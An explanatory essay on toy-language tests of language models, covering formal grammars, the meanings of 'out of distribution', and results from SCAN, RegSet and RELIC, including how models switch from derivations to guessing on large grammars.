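# Toy-language tests of language models: whether they show out-of-distribution generalisation, and what follows from a pass or a fail

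## Grammars, formal languages and the meanings of "out of distribution"

In a toy-language test, researchers invent a small artificial language, write down all its rules, and measure how well a language model can work with them. A language model is a neural network trained to predict the next piece of a text; ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude are built on such models. The invented language may be a random grammar or a code that shifts letters along the alphabet, and some researchers instead use real programming languages that few people write in. Because the rules are exact, a short program can check every answer, and researchers can make the task harder by adding rules or lengthening the strings.

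Researchers turned to toy languages because language models train on so much text that a right answer to an ordinary question may come from something very similar in the training data. A newly invented language gives some protection against that, though it is less clear what a good score then shows. Researchers usually say that the model has generalised "out of distribution", meaning roughly that it has coped with something unlike its training data, but they use the phrase for quite different things.

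### Strings, rules and derivations

The vocabulary comes from formal language theory, a branch of mathematics that Noam Chomsky put into its modern form while studying human language. *Artificial grammar learning meets formal language theory* (Fitch and Friederici, 2012) gives the basic definitions. An alphabet is a finite set of symbols, a string is a finite sequence of those symbols, and a language is any set of such strings. The definitions don't involve meaning, so a formal language can contain "cat" and exclude "katze" without either string standing for an animal.

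One can define a small language by listing its strings. An infinite language needs a grammar, which is a finite list of rewriting rules that generates exactly the strings of the language. Here is one with five rules:

```
S -> A B
S -> A T
T -> S B
A -> a
B -> b
```

The arrow means "may be replaced by". The lower-case letters are terminals, the symbols that make up finished strings. The capitals are nonterminals, placeholders that have to disappear before a string is finished, and S is the one from which every string starts. A derivation is the series of replacements that leads from S to a finished string. This is a derivation of aabb:

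```
S
A T          by S -> A T
a T          by A -> a
a S B        by T -> S B
a A B B      by S -> A B
a a B B      by A -> a
a a b B      by B -> b
a a b b      by B -> b
```

If the derivation had begun with S -> A B, it would have ended at ab after three replacements. Applying S -> A T and then T -> S B replaces S with A S B, so each use of this pair adds exactly one a and one b to the final string. The grammar therefore generates ab, aabb, aaabbb and so on without end, but it cannot generate aab. Deriving a string with n a's takes 4n − 1 replacements. Mathematicians write the language as aⁿbⁿ.

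Recognition is the reverse task of deciding whether a given string belongs to the language. For aⁿbⁿ, it is enough to check that all the a's come before the b's and that there are equal numbers of each. A grammar with several hundred rules usually has no such shortcut, and a standard method is to fill in a table of which nonterminals could have produced each stretch of the string.

### Regular and context-free languages

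Languages differ in how powerful a machine must be to recognise them. A regular language is one that a machine with a fixed, finite number of states can recognise by reading each string once from left to right. "All strings with an even number of a's" is regular, since the machine needs only two states to track whether the count so far is even or odd. The language aⁿbⁿ, in which a run of a's is followed by the same number of b's, is not regular. Suppose a machine has ten states and reads runs of one a, two a's, and so on up to eleven. At least two of those runs must leave it in the same state, and from then on it treats them alike. It will therefore either accept a string with the wrong number of b's or reject one with the right number. The same argument applies to a machine with any fixed number of states, using longer runs.

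The machine lacks open-ended memory, and a modest form of it is enough. Fitch and Friederici describe a stack, a memory that returns only the item placed on it last, like a pile of trays in a cafeteria. A machine with a stack can add an item for each a and remove one for each b. Such machines recognise the context-free languages, which are the languages of grammars whose rules each replace a single nonterminal, regardless of the symbols around it. All five rules above have that form. The context-sensitive languages, such as aⁿbⁿcⁿ, are the next class up, followed by the languages that a Turing machine, the general mathematical model of a computer, can recognise. These classes form the Chomsky hierarchy, in which each class contains the ones below it. Human languages seem to fall just above the context-free class, while context-free grammars describe most of the phrase structure of programming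 languages. Most of the toy languages that researchers have used to test language models are regular or context-free.

### Three ways to give a model the rules

Experimenters can teach a language model a toy language by training it on many examples, giving it the rules, or having it infer the rules from a few examples. Their choice matters a good deal for what a test result means.

The experimenter can train the model on strings that the rules produce. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, wrote context-free grammars that produce strings up to 729 symbols long, sampled a large corpus from them, and trained small models from scratch to predict the next symbol. The models saw only this corpus, which did not include the grammar's rules. To test a model, they gave it the first 50 symbols of a new string and checked whether its completion obeyed the grammar.

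The experimenter can instead put the rules in the prompt, the text that a trained model receives as input. Petty, Hu and colleagues (2025) did this in *RELIC* with random context-free grammars. Each prompt contains a list of rules such as "S -> NT97 NT1" and "NT171 -> 't59'", a string, and a yes-or-no question about whether the grammar generates that string. They left out example strings because a model might use them to pick up superficial differences between valid and invalid strings, and a good score would then be weak evidence that it had followed the rules. They treat the task as a formal counterpart of instruction following, with the grammar as the instructions.

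The remaining option is to show example strings in the prompt and leave the model to infer the rules. *Randomly Sampled Language Reasoning Problems Elucidate Limitations of In-Context Learning* (Gupta, Sanders and Solar-Lezama, 2025) includes a task whose prompt contains 30 ten-symbol strings from a random regular language and the first five symbols of another string, which the model has to complete. Examples never fully determine the rules. The strings ab, aabb and aaabbb fit aⁿbⁿ, but they also fit "any number of a's, then any number of b's", so a model that answers aab has not contradicted the examples.

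Some experiments combine the methods. Akyürek, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *In-Context Language Learning*, trained models from scratch on strings from many random regular languages, then tested them on languages they had not been trained on. Training gives the models practice at inferring rules, but the rules of the test language come only from the examples in the prompt.

### The statistical definition

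In statistics, a distribution assigns a probability to every item that a source might produce. Call the source of the training data D and the source of the test data D′. A test is in distribution if D′ is the same as D, and out of distribution if they differ. The review *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (2022) writes the condition as p(x₁, y₁) ≠ p(x₂, y₂), where x is an input, y is the right output, and the numbers mark the two sets of data. It then splits the probability into two factors:

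p(x, y) = p(x) · p(y | x)

Test data can differ from training data in how often each input appears and in which output is right for a given input (the task). If only the input frequencies change, the model faces unfamiliar inputs under the same rules, which statisticians call covariate shift. If only the task changes, familiar inputs have different right answers, which is called concept shift. Both can change together.

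Because the definition is about sources, a string that the model has never seen is still in distribution if it comes from the same source as the training strings. Almost every test string in Allen-Zhu and Li's experiment is new only in this weak sense, because their hardest grammar probably generates more than 10⁸⁰ strings.

Classical learning theory explains why a model that does well on samples from D will do well on further samples from D, but it offers no such guarantee for D′. Aaronson, Lee and Li (2026), in *Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, give the example of a network that learns to tell cats from dogs on photographs whose top-left pixel is always red. The network may have learned "cat or dog", or equally "cat or dog, but the other way round if that pixel is yellow". Both hypotheses fit every training photograph, but they give opposite answers when that pixel is yellow.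 Aaronson and colleagues prove that a learned rule carries over when it and the true rule both depend on only a few features of the input and those features are distributed alike in training and test, even if everything else about the inputs changes.

This comes up constantly in toy languages, and length is the clearest example. *On the Spatiotemporal Dynamics of Generalization in Neural Networks* (2026) points out that if every training sequence has at most 16 symbols, then a sequence of 100 symbols is outside the training distribution. Its probability there was zero, and the training data are compatible with any behaviour at that length.

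### Five kinds of novelty

"Different from the training data" covers both small and very large differences. A made-up language with two operations helps to separate them. *Shift* moves every letter one place along the alphabet (Z becomes A), and *turn* moves the first letter of the string to the end. Suppose a model trains on thousands of random four-letter strings, each with two operations to carry out, and the pair is always either *shift, shift* or *turn, turn*. By chance, the string HOME is not among them.

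| Kind of novelty | Test item | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| New instance | HOME: shift, shift | JQOG |
| New combination | HOME: shift, turn | PNFI |
| Greater length | PLANET: shift, shift | RNCPGV |
| New rules | HOME: skip, skip, where the prompt explains that *skip* leaves the first letter alone and moves each of the others three places on | HUSK |
| New procedure | Find the shortest list of operations that turns HOME into PNFI | shift, turn (in either order) |

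A new instance is an unseen item that follows familiar rules. It is in distribution if the experimenter randomly selects the test and training strings in the same way.

A new combination pairs operations that each appeared in training, but never together. A model has what it needs to handle the pair if it has learned what shift and turn each do on their own, but it will fail if it has learned that the two operations are always the same, a rule that nothing in its training data contradicted.

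Greater length means more symbols or more steps than any training item had, so PLANET and HOME with five shifts (MTRJ) are both examples. Greater length and new combinations both leave the rules unchanged, and statisticians call both covariate shift.

When the rules are new, the model has to get them from the prompt, whether the experimenter states them there or only shows worked examples. No amount of training on shift and turn could supply the right answer for HOME under the new rules. The general method still applies, which is to go through the letters, change each as the rule requires, and repeat for the next operation.

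That method does not help with a new procedure. The last item in the table uses only the two old operations, but a model could carry out both perfectly and still fail, because it has only executed lists of operations and now has to search for one. A new procedure is the hardest of the five kinds to establish, because doing so requires knowing whether the model's training data ever taught it to search, perhaps in a quite different setting.

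Published labels do not match this list exactly. *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* (2025) uses a similar letter code. If the training string is APPL, the study counts a test on APPL as in distribution, a test on PALP (the same letters in another order) as "compositional", and only a test on APPY, which contains the unseen letter Y, as "out of distribution". Under the bare statistical definition, PALP could also be out of distribution if the source of the training strings could never have produced it.

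### Which data are the reference?

The five labels above all assume a single body of data, the made-up training set, but models in actual use have several. Developers first pretrain a model on a very large body of text, then fine-tune it on smaller sets, such as instructions paired with good responses, and users may add examples in the prompt. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AIs Are the Missing Paradigm for Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Foundation Models*, therefore define "out of distribution" separately for each stage of training. Their example is a coding instruction in an unusual format, which may be in distribution for the pretraining text but out of distribution for the fine-tuning data. They argue that a model that fails on such an instruction has the knowledge it needs but fails to follow the instruction.

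The item "HOME: shift, turn" was a new combination for the small model. For a large model pretrained on web text, which is bound to include explanations of letter-shifting codes, the same item may well be only a new instance. If the prompt also contains eight worked examples, four of "shift, shift" and four of "turn, turn", the item is again a new combination relative to the prompt.

In *Testing the General Deductive Reasoning Capacity of Large Language Models*, Saparov, Pang and colleagues (2023) use "OOD" to stand for "out-of-demonstration", meaning different from the examples in the prompt. They gave large pretrained models eight worked proofs and then asked for a different kind of proof, which might need a deduction rule that the eight had not used, more steps, more premises per step, or several rules together. For instance, after proofs of the form "Alex is a dog. All dogs are mammals.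 Alex is a mammal", a model might have to produce a proof by contradiction. They used invented words such as "wumpus" to stop models from relying on facts about real animals, but proof by contradiction is still not new to a model that has read textbooks. "OOD" in this paper therefore does not mean "unlike anything in training", though it is easy to misread it that way.

Outsiders mostly cannot check whether the training data of frontier models, the most capable general models at a given date, contained material similar to a test. Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026) write in *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* that very little is known about the design and training of the models behind ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, because developers guard the details to keep their competitive advantage. Downloadable weights, the numbers that training produced, do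 not automatically solve the problem, because a company can release them without the training text. Even a published corpus would be hard to search for everything that resembles a given test.

The 2022 review calls the result "assumed shift", meaning that a study is presented as a test of generalisation but nobody has verified that the test data differ from the training data. Its survey of 619 experiments found the share of such studies rising, and it suggests that ever larger and often unpublished training corpora are probably the main cause. A model can then look robust only because the benchmark resembles its pretraining data, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes in a chapter on pretrained models.

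Researchers have two main ways round this. One is to generate test items at random from a space so large that no training set could have covered it. Petty and colleagues reason that the number of possible pairs of grammar and string grows so fast that the chance of drawing one a model has already seen is tiny. Gupta and colleagues concede that this argument fails for their own languages, which come from three-state machines, because only 78,786 such machines exist. Choosing at random does at least keep them from favouring the well-known ones. Even where the argument holds, it shows that the item is new but not whether the rules or the procedure are. Researchers therefore still disagree about which of these tests should be called "out of distribution".

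The other way is to replace the frontier model with a small one trained on data that the experimenter knows completely. Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026) did this in *At the Edge of Understanding* because they found it hard to say what would be truly out of distribution for a massively pretrained model. They trained a 25-million-parameter network on simple machine-written stories that they expected to contain no spelling mistakes. A typo in a test sentence would therefore be unlike anything the network had seen, whereas a model trained on the web would already have seen typos.

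## Early tests with SCAN commands and regular expressions

Toy languages became a standard test of neural networks because of an old dispute about the human mind. In 1988 Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argued that anyone who understands "John saw Mary" also understands "Mary saw John", and that neural networks did not explain why the two abilities come together. Similarly, someone who learns a made-up verb, "to dax", immediately understands "dax twice". Lake and Baroni (2017) tested neural networks for this ability in *Generalization without Systematicity*, using a toy language called SCAN.

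### The SCAN commands

SCAN pairs simple English commands with sequences of actions. "Jump twice", for instance, means JUMP JUMP. The language has 13 words and six actions, and these are the main rules for translating one into the other:

```
[jump]            = JUMP      (likewise walk, look, run)
[turn left]       = LTURN
[u left]          = LTURN [u]
[u opposite left] = LTURN LTURN [u]
[u around left]   = LTURN [u] LTURN [u] LTURN [u] LTURN [u]
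[x twice]         = [x] [x]
[x thrice]        = [x] [x] [x]
[x and y]         = [x] [y]
[x after y]       = [y] [x]
```

Here u stands for one of the four verbs, while x and y can also be longer phrases. The rules for "right" have RTURN in place of LTURN. To translate "jump twice after run left", one starts with "after", which puts the second part first:

```
[jump twice after run left]
= [run left] [jump twice]
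= LTURN [run] [jump] [jump]
= LTURN RUN JUMP JUMP
```

A separate grammar defines the commands. It allows 34 basic phrases, such as "jump" and "jump around left". Each can stand alone or be followed by "twice" or "thrice", which gives 102 phrases. A command is either one of these phrases or two of them joined by "and" or "after", so SCAN contains 102 + 2 × 102² = 20,910 commands. Unlike the grammar for aⁿbⁿ, this one has no recursive rules, so the language is finite.

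### The original splits and scores

Lake and Baroni trained recurrent networks from scratch on some of the commands and tested them on others. These networks read a command one word at a time. Each division of the commands into training and test sets is called a split. The scores below are averages over five runs of the best of 180 network configurations.

| Split | Training commands | Test commands | Best score |
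|---|---|---|---|
| Random | A random 80% | The other 20% | 99.8% |
| Length | All 16,990 that need at most 22 actions | The 3,920 that need 24 to 48 actions | 20.8% |
| New verb, "turn left" | "Turn left" on its own, and all commands without it | Longer commands containing "turn left" | 90.3% |
| New verb, "jump" | "Jump" on its own, and all commands without it | Longer commands containing "jump" | 1.2% |

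The random split mostly tests new instances. Lake and Baroni found that a network trained on only 4% of the commands got about 93% of the rest right. But even a random 2% of the commands contained every phrase that the test commands joined with "and" or "after", an average of eight times each.

On the length split, the networks failed partly because they stopped too early. When Lake and Baroni forced them to produce the right number of actions, the best score rose, but only to 60.2%. *The EOS Decision and Length Extrapolation* (2020) points out that a command such as "walk around left thrice" takes 24 actions by itself, which is too long for the training set, yet about 80% of the test commands include something of that form. The split therefore tests a new combination as well as greater length.

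The two verbs gave very different results because the networks had seen the action LTURN in many contexts during training, including the translations of commands such as "walk left", but had seen JUMP only as the translation of "jump" on its own. Even with "turn left", where the networks succeeded overall, one network correctly translated "jump right and turn left twice" but, oddly, failed on "jump right and turn left".

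Lake and Baroni conceded that one could read these failures as confirming a basic principle of statistical learning, that training and test data should come from the same distribution. But they replied that the two distributions differ much more in their words than in their rules. The training data show "twice" with many verbs, and a network that had extracted the rule [x twice] = [x] [x] would need only the meaning of "jump" to handle "jump twice".

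Small changes to the training data raised scores considerably. After Lake and Baroni added eight longer commands with "jump", a network got 38.3% of the remaining ones right, and after they added 32, it got 88.4%. Patel, Bhattamishra and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting the Compositional Generalization Abilities of Neural Sequence Models*, got near-perfect scores on new verbs from standard networks by making simple changes to the training data alone. I take the low score on "jump" as evidence about one training set and one family of networks, but only weak evidence about neural networks in general.

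### Pretraining and least-to-most prompting

Those networks had been trained only on SCAN. Furrer, van Zee and colleagues (2020), in *Compositional Generalization in Semantic Parsing*, instead fine-tuned T5, a family of models pretrained on English text. The smallest T5 scored 84.1% on the "jump" split, against 1.4% for the same network without pretraining, and the next size up scored 99.5%. On the length split, pretraining lowered the smallest model's score from 19.4% to 10.9%, and the largest T5, with 11 billion parameters, scored 2.0%.

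Furrer and colleagues suggest that pretraining gives similar words similar internal representations, which makes it easy to substitute "jump" for "walk". If so, the verb was new relative to the SCAN training set but already familiar to the models from pretraining. *The Validity of Evaluation Results* (2023) supports this explanation with an experiment on tests of this kind. When the data used words that pretraining had not covered, pretrained models scored much lower, but models without pretraining did not.

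The length split gave way to a change of prompt. Zhou, Schärli and colleagues (2022), in *Least-to-Most Prompting Enables Complex Reasoning in Large Language Models*, used code-davinci-002, a version of OpenAI's GPT-3, and did no further training. Their method, least-to-most prompting, has two stages. The prompt for the first stage contains eight examples of how to break a long command into shorter ones. Given "look around right thrice and walk twice", the model produces this list:

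```
look right
look around right
look around right thrice
walk twice
```

In the second stage, the model translates the items in order, with 14 worked translations in the prompt. Each answer goes into the prompt for the next item, so when the model reaches "look around right thrice", it already has the translation of "look around right" and only needs to repeat it three times.

With this method, code-davinci-002 got 99.7% of the length split right. It scored 16.2% with a chain-of-thought prompt, which has the model write intermediate steps before its answer. That prompt contained the same 14 translations but nothing about breaking up commands, so the improvement came from the decomposition. The method helped weaker models less, and code-davinci-001 reached 60.7% with it. In most of its 13 errors, code-davinci-002 confused "after" with "and". In the others it made mistakes in repetition, such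 as applying "thrice" to four repeats and getting nine instead of twelve.

Much less of the task was new to the model by this point. Zhou and colleagues chose the 14 translations to cover the meaning of every SCAN command, and used the other eight examples to teach the procedure. One of those eight, "look around right thrice and walk", has the form that the original training set lacked. The model could also write "LOOK" * 2 instead of LOOK LOOK and leave a script to expand it, so it never had to write out 48 actions. It still had to combine the pieces correctly in thousands of commands that were not in the prompt. The result shows that the model could carry out a procedure it had been taught, but not whether it could have found one itself.

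Ordinary fine-tuning still does badly on the length split. In *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization*, Fu and Liu (2026) fine-tuned two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, to imitate correct translations. The models scored 18.4% and 11.9%. Reinforcement learning that rewarded finished answers raised their best scores only to 22.7% and 23.4%.

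### Training on many small grammars

In *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, Lake and Baroni (2023) returned to training small networks from scratch, but with a different method, called meta-learning. Their network had about 1.4 million parameters and was a transformer, the design that current language models use. They trained it on a long series of small tasks called episodes, each with its own word meanings. An episode contains some worked examples and a new command to translate, so the network has to infer the meanings from the examples.

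For SCAN, Lake and Baroni made the episodes by shuffling the meanings of the verbs and directions. "Jump" might mean WALK in one episode and LOOK in the next, while words such as "twice" kept their meanings. In the test, "jump" had its original meaning, and one of the examples stated it. The meta-trained network got 99.78% of the "jump" split right, while a network of the same design with ordinary training got less than 1%. But the meta-trained network got everything wrong on the length split.

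During training, the shuffling had put the word "jump" into many kinds of longer commands, but with other meanings. The test required the network to work out a verb's meaning from an example and then use the verb in a longer command, which it had already practised. Lake and Baroni conclude that the method works when a new episode is in distribution relative to the training episodes, even if the test command is out of distribution relative to the examples within its episode.

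One study compared a neural network with people on a language of nonsense words and coloured circles. "Dax" might mean a red circle, and "fep" might mean that the preceding circle appears three times. The network trained on 100,000 episodes, each with a random grammar of this type. The 25 human participants answered correctly 80.7% of the time, while the network's most systematic run was always correct when it chose its most probable answers.

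Other researchers dispute how much this shows. Lake and Baroni checked that their 200 validation grammars differed from the training grammars, but *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy* (Woydt, Wüst and colleagues, 2025) found that 179 of them used the same combination of operations as a training grammar, with different words naming the operations. *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands* (Goodale and Mascarenhas, 2026) tested the network on 100 new commands in the language of the human experiment. The network was right on 51 of them however the words and colours were assigned, and always wrong on 25. It could learn a word meaning "repeat n times" for n from 2 to 8, the range in its training data, but not for 1 or 9. Its failure to repeat something once suggests that it had not acquired a general idea of repetition.

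### Regular expressions as instructions

In all these experiments, the models had to infer the rules from examples. *A Neuroscience-Inspired Dual-Process Model of Compositional Generalization* (2025) describes a system that was given the rules as instructions, as in RELIC. It trained on random grammars and never on SCAN commands, but it got 99.59% of the commands right when given a specification of SCAN's grammar.

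Finlayson, Richardson and colleagues had already built a test on this idea, RegSet, in *What Makes Instruction Learning Hard?* (2022). Its instructions are regular expressions, a compact notation that describes regular languages and that programmers use to search text. Letters stand for themselves, and two expressions side by side mean the first followed by the second. A vertical bar means "or", and a star means "any number of times, including none". Given an expression, the model must decide whether a string fits the pattern.

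Take the expression b|(b(a|b))\*. It accepts either the single letter b or any number of two-letter blocks, each made up of b and then either letter. To check a string other than b, one cuts it into pairs:

```
babb  ->  ba bb    every pair starts with b       fits
bbab  ->  bb ab    the second pair starts with a  does not fit
bab   ->  ba b     one letter is left over        does not fit
```

SCAN does not clearly separate an instruction from the data it applies to, because a command such as "jump twice" is a complete instruction with only one right answer. In RegSet, each instruction applies to many strings, so researchers can measure how well a model follows it.

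Finlayson and colleagues fine-tuned ByT5-Large, a relative of T5 with 1.2 billion parameters that reads text character by character. The training set had 1,000 expressions with 20 strings each, all labelled true or false. The test used 500 other expressions, with about 200 strings each on average. No two expressions described the same language, so every language in the test was new to the model. The notation and the task were the same as in training.

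The model classified 97.1% of the strings correctly on average. Finlayson and colleagues preferred a stricter measure, the share of expressions on which the model got at least 90% of the strings right, and that was 89.6%. Several properties made an expression harder:

- **Counting in cycles.** Some languages require keeping track of whether a number is odd or even, or of a similar cycle. The model reached the 90% mark on 71.9% of these expressions, against 91.9% of the others.
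- **Many matching strings.** It reached the mark on only 57.5% of expressions that matched more than 64 strings of up to 14 letters, against 95.1% of those that matched fewer.
- **More operations.** Expressions with six operations, the maximum, were somewhat harder than shorter ones.
- **More to keep track of.** The model made more errors on strings that take the smallest possible recognising machine through many different states.

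Unfamiliar parts seemed to matter too, but the effect vanished when Finlayson and colleagues compared expressions with equal numbers of operations.

They then built a hard set from expressions that require counting in cycles and match many strings, paired with strings that visit at least five states. The expression worked through above has all these properties. The model got 72% of strings of this kind right, where guessing would get 50%. After training on 1,000 hard expressions, it reached the 90% mark on 65.6% of new hard ones. Its average accuracy on individual strings was 88.9%, but it was perfect on only 15.2% of the expressions.

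Those training and test expressions came from the same source. Training on the original set and testing on the hard one lowered the share from 65.6% to 23.4%. The reverse gave only 11.0%, even though the original expressions were mostly easier and used the same few operations. That result would be hard to explain if the model had learned what the notation means in general.

### What later tests took from this work

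A single SCAN score is weak evidence of how well a model generalises. Furrer and colleagues found that a model's rank on one split poorly predicted its rank on another. A network designed with SCAN in mind scored 98.8% on "jump" but 2.0% on a split that keeps the individual rules about equally common in training and test while making their combinations as different as possible. Some experiments also changed one thing at a time, which let researchers identify what improved the results. Zhou and colleagues tested the same model with and without the decomposition, and Lake and Baroni trained the same design both with meta-learning and in the ordinary way.

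RegSet added scoring of each instruction on many inputs, and RELIC later extended the use of rules as instructions to context-free grammars. The scores come from small networks, GPT-3 models of 2022 and fine-tuned models with at most 11 billion parameters, so they do not describe current models. Accuracy on SCAN's length split rose from 20.8% to 99.7% in five years, and low scores in rare programming languages later rose similarly.

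## Deciding whether a string fits a grammar given in the prompt

A person could check a string against most of the patterns in RegSet by reading it once. Context-free grammars take more work, because there are usually many ways to divide a string and perhaps only one leads to a derivation. Petty and colleagues built RELIC (Recognition of Languages In-Context) to test how well general-purpose language models handle such grammars when each prompt contains a new one, often with hundreds of rules. Most models did well on small grammars and short strings but did little better than guessing on large grammars. They also wrote less as the task got harder, which Petty and colleagues call "quiet quitting".

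### Making the grammars and strings

To make a grammar, a program first picks how many terminals, nonterminals, lexical rules and branching rules to use, with each number below 500. A lexical rule turns a nonterminal into a terminal, like A -> a. A branching rule turns a nonterminal into two nonterminals, like S -> A B. The program draws rules at random from all possible rules of these types, then removes those that can never be used to produce a string. A grammar with only these two types of rule is in Chomsky normal form. The five-rule grammar for aⁿbⁿ also has this form, with two lexical rules and three branching rules.

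Petty and colleagues made about 1,000 grammars and kept the 200 in which the four numbers were least correlated. This helped them separate the effect of having more rules from that of having more symbols.

For each grammar and each length from 1 to 50 symbols, Petty and colleagues aimed for ten valid strings and ten invalid ones. To make a valid string, their program begins with the start symbol S and chooses at random among the rules that apply until only terminals remain. To make an invalid string, it puts random terminals in a row and discards the result if the grammar can generate it. Most of these invalid strings are probably far from valid. They also wrote code that makes near misses by slightly changing valid strings, but left these out because the models already did badly on the easier kind.

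The number of possible grammars is practically endless. There are at least 2^(n³ + nt − 2n) grammars with n nonterminals and t terminals. With ten of each, that is at least 2¹⁰⁸⁰, or about 10³²⁵.

### The table method and its cost

The standard table method for recognition is CYK, named after Cocke, Younger and Kasami. It requires a grammar in Chomsky normal form, and each table entry lists the nonterminals that could have produced one stretch of the string. The algorithm first fills in the entries for single symbols, using the lexical rules. Any longer stretch must come from a branching rule, so the algorithm splits it in two at every possible place and checks whether some rule joins a nonterminal from the left part to one from the right.

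The branching rules for aⁿbⁿ are S -> A B, S -> A T and T -> S B. This is the table for aabb, with a dash where no nonterminal fits:

```
1 symbol     a: A     a: A     b: B     b: B
2 symbols    aa: -    ab: S    bb: -
3 symbols    aab: -   abb: T
4 symbols    aabb: S
```

The entry for ab is S because of the rule S -> A B. The substring abb splits into ab (S) and b (B), so T -> S B gives T. The whole string splits into a (A) and abb (T), so S -> A T gives S. Since S can produce the whole string, the grammar generates aabb.

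The table for abab ends differently:

```
1 symbol     a: A     b: B     a: A     b: B
2 symbols    ab: S    ba: -    ab: S
3 symbols    aba: -   bab: -
4 symbols    abab: -
```

Only the split of abab into ab and ab has a table entry for both parts, and no rule has S S on its right-hand side, so the grammar does not generate abab. The table proves this without a search through possible derivations, which would be endless in a grammar with recursive rules unless their length were limited.

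A string of n symbols contains n − k + 1 stretches of length k, and each has k − 1 places to cut. Over all lengths, that makes (n³ − n)/6 cuts, which is 10 for a string of four symbols and 20,825 for a string of 50. With up to 500 branching rules, the largest RELIC items would take about ten million checks if a solver tried every rule at every cut. A careful solver can skip many of these. In each table above, for example, four of the ten cuts have a dash on one side, so no rule can apply there.

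The cubic growth is a classic result. Faster methods exist, and *The Generation-Recognition Asymmetry* (2026) cites one whose running time grows as n^2.81, but Petty and colleagues think a large improvement is unlikely.

A transformer that has to answer at once can do only a limited amount of computation, and most complexity theorists believe that this is too little for context-free recognition in general. A chain of thought makes the task possible, but Petty and colleagues calculate that the number of steps must grow in proportion to the number of rules, and at least as fast as the string length to the power 1.7, so doubling the length would more than triple the steps.

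### Scores from spring 2025

Petty and colleagues tested five OpenAI models between 14 April and 1 May 2025, as well as three small models with downloadable weights. Three of the eight (o3, o4-mini and the small DeepSeek model) are reasoning models, trained to write a long chain of thought before answering. The scores give equal weight to valid and invalid strings, so a model that always gives the same answer gets 50%.

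| Model | Accuracy (%) | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 70.4 | 1.9 |
| gpt-4.1-mini | 63.4 | 1.9 |
| o4-mini | 59.2 | 3.5 |
| gpt-4.1-nano | 54.1 | 3.0 |
| gpt-4.1 | 53.9 | 4.5 |
| Gemma 3, 1 billion parameters | 48.8 | 2.3 |
| Gemma 3, 4 billion parameters | 48.7 | 2.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 47.9 | 3.3 |

Only the top three are clearly above chance. Oddly, gpt-4.1-mini beat both gpt-4.1 and o4-mini, which the models' tendencies to answer yes or no may partly explain. gpt-4.1 answered no for most strings at every length. The two smaller gpt-4.1 models answered yes more often as strings got longer, and did so for nearly all strings of 50 symbols. Length also carries some information about the right answer, because many grammars cannot produce strings of every length, so a model that guessed from length alone could score a little above 50%.

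The averages combine easy and very hard items. The number of branching rules was the best predictor of accuracy. Accuracy fell roughly with the logarithm of that number, so going from 5 rules to 50 lowered accuracy about as much as going from 50 to 500. With close to 500 branching rules, every model, including o3, was at or below chance. Accuracy also fell with string length, most steeply between 5 and 15 symbols, depending on the model.

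The same grammars were hard for most of the models, even among grammars of similar size. That could be because some grammars are harder to work with, but a shared tendency to answer "no" would also produce some agreement.

The RELIC scores all come from runs in spring 2025, so they do not describe the models of late 2026. The journal version of the paper, which appeared in July 2026, reports the same runs. The DeepSeek score is also weak evidence about that model's ability, because Petty and colleagues allowed it only 2,048 tokens (words or pieces of words) per answer, which is very little for a reasoning model.

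### From derivations to guesses

OpenAI hides the chains of thought of o3 and o4-mini, but Petty and colleagues could read those of the other models. On easy items, the models often found a proper derivation. Given the string t30 t24 t24 t23 t4, gpt-4.1-mini listed the four places where it could cut the string in two, tried them, and settled on the cut just before t4. The rule S -> NT5 NT2 joins the two parts, and NT2 can produce t4. For the longer part, the model applied the rule NT5 -> NT0 NT5 three times, with NT0 producing the first three symbols in turn, and then replaced the last NT5 with t23. This method works from the top down without a table, but it proves that the string is valid.

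The small DeepSeek model failed in some strange ways. In one case it began to look for a derivation, then switched to counting the string's symbols and got 41 instead of 46. It then found that the rules S -> NT97 NT1 and NT97 -> t75 could produce the first symbol. Because the grammar also had the rule NT1 -> t1, the model concluded that t1 had to come second, and it rejected the string because the second symbol was t104. But NT1 could have had other rules, and it needed to produce all the remaining symbols, not just one.

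In another case, the string was the single symbol t136, and the model accepted it after finding a rule that produces t136. A single symbol is never valid in RELIC, because every rule for S produces two nonterminals and no rule removes a symbol. The model rejected a third string because the string lacked t27, a symbol that was not in the grammar. That string happened to be invalid, so the answer counted as correct.

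To measure how often models guessed, Petty and colleagues had GPT-5 sort the chains of thought of the three gpt-4.1 models. The categories included answers that gave a full derivation or showed that none existed, and answers that relied on loose cues such as length. GPT-5 matched the human judges' majority label on 83% of 62 test cases. In all three models, the share of rule-based answers peaked at short strings, then fell quickly as guessing became more common. GPT-5 did not reliably catch mistakes in individual steps, so the share of sound derivations was probably lower than the share it counted as rule-based.

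The number of tokens in the models' answers followed a similar course. A correct general method needs more steps as strings get longer, but the answers grew slowly, peaked at roughly a tenth of the available tokens, and then shrank. In the gpt-4.1 models, the peak came at about the string length where guesses began to replace derivations.

### Effort and ability

Token counts for o3 and o4-mini rose and fell in the same way. Petty and colleagues conclude that these models must also have switched to guessing, on tasks where they could have succeeded with a better strategy. I find it fairly convincing that the models switched to guessing, but I am much less convinced that a better strategy would have let them succeed.

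Some strings can be classified with less computation than theory requires of a method that works for every string. With the aⁿbⁿ grammar, for example, one can immediately reject any string that starts with b. A shorter answer could therefore mean that the model has found a valid shortcut. But valid shortcuts would have kept accuracy high, and it fell towards 50%, so the model was mostly not carrying a correct method through to the end in its hidden chains of thought.

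The hardest items may have needed more tokens than o3 could produce. *Evaluating the Formal Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models through Chomsky Hierarchy* (Dong, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) lists 100,000 tokens as the most that o3 can produce in one answer. At only five tokens per cut, the full table for a 50-symbol string would take about 104,000 tokens. Skipping empty entries would reduce that, but looking through hundreds of rules at each cut would take more than five tokens. A 15-symbol string has only 560 cuts, which would take 28,000 tokens even at 50 tokens each, so the token limit does not explain failures at that length.

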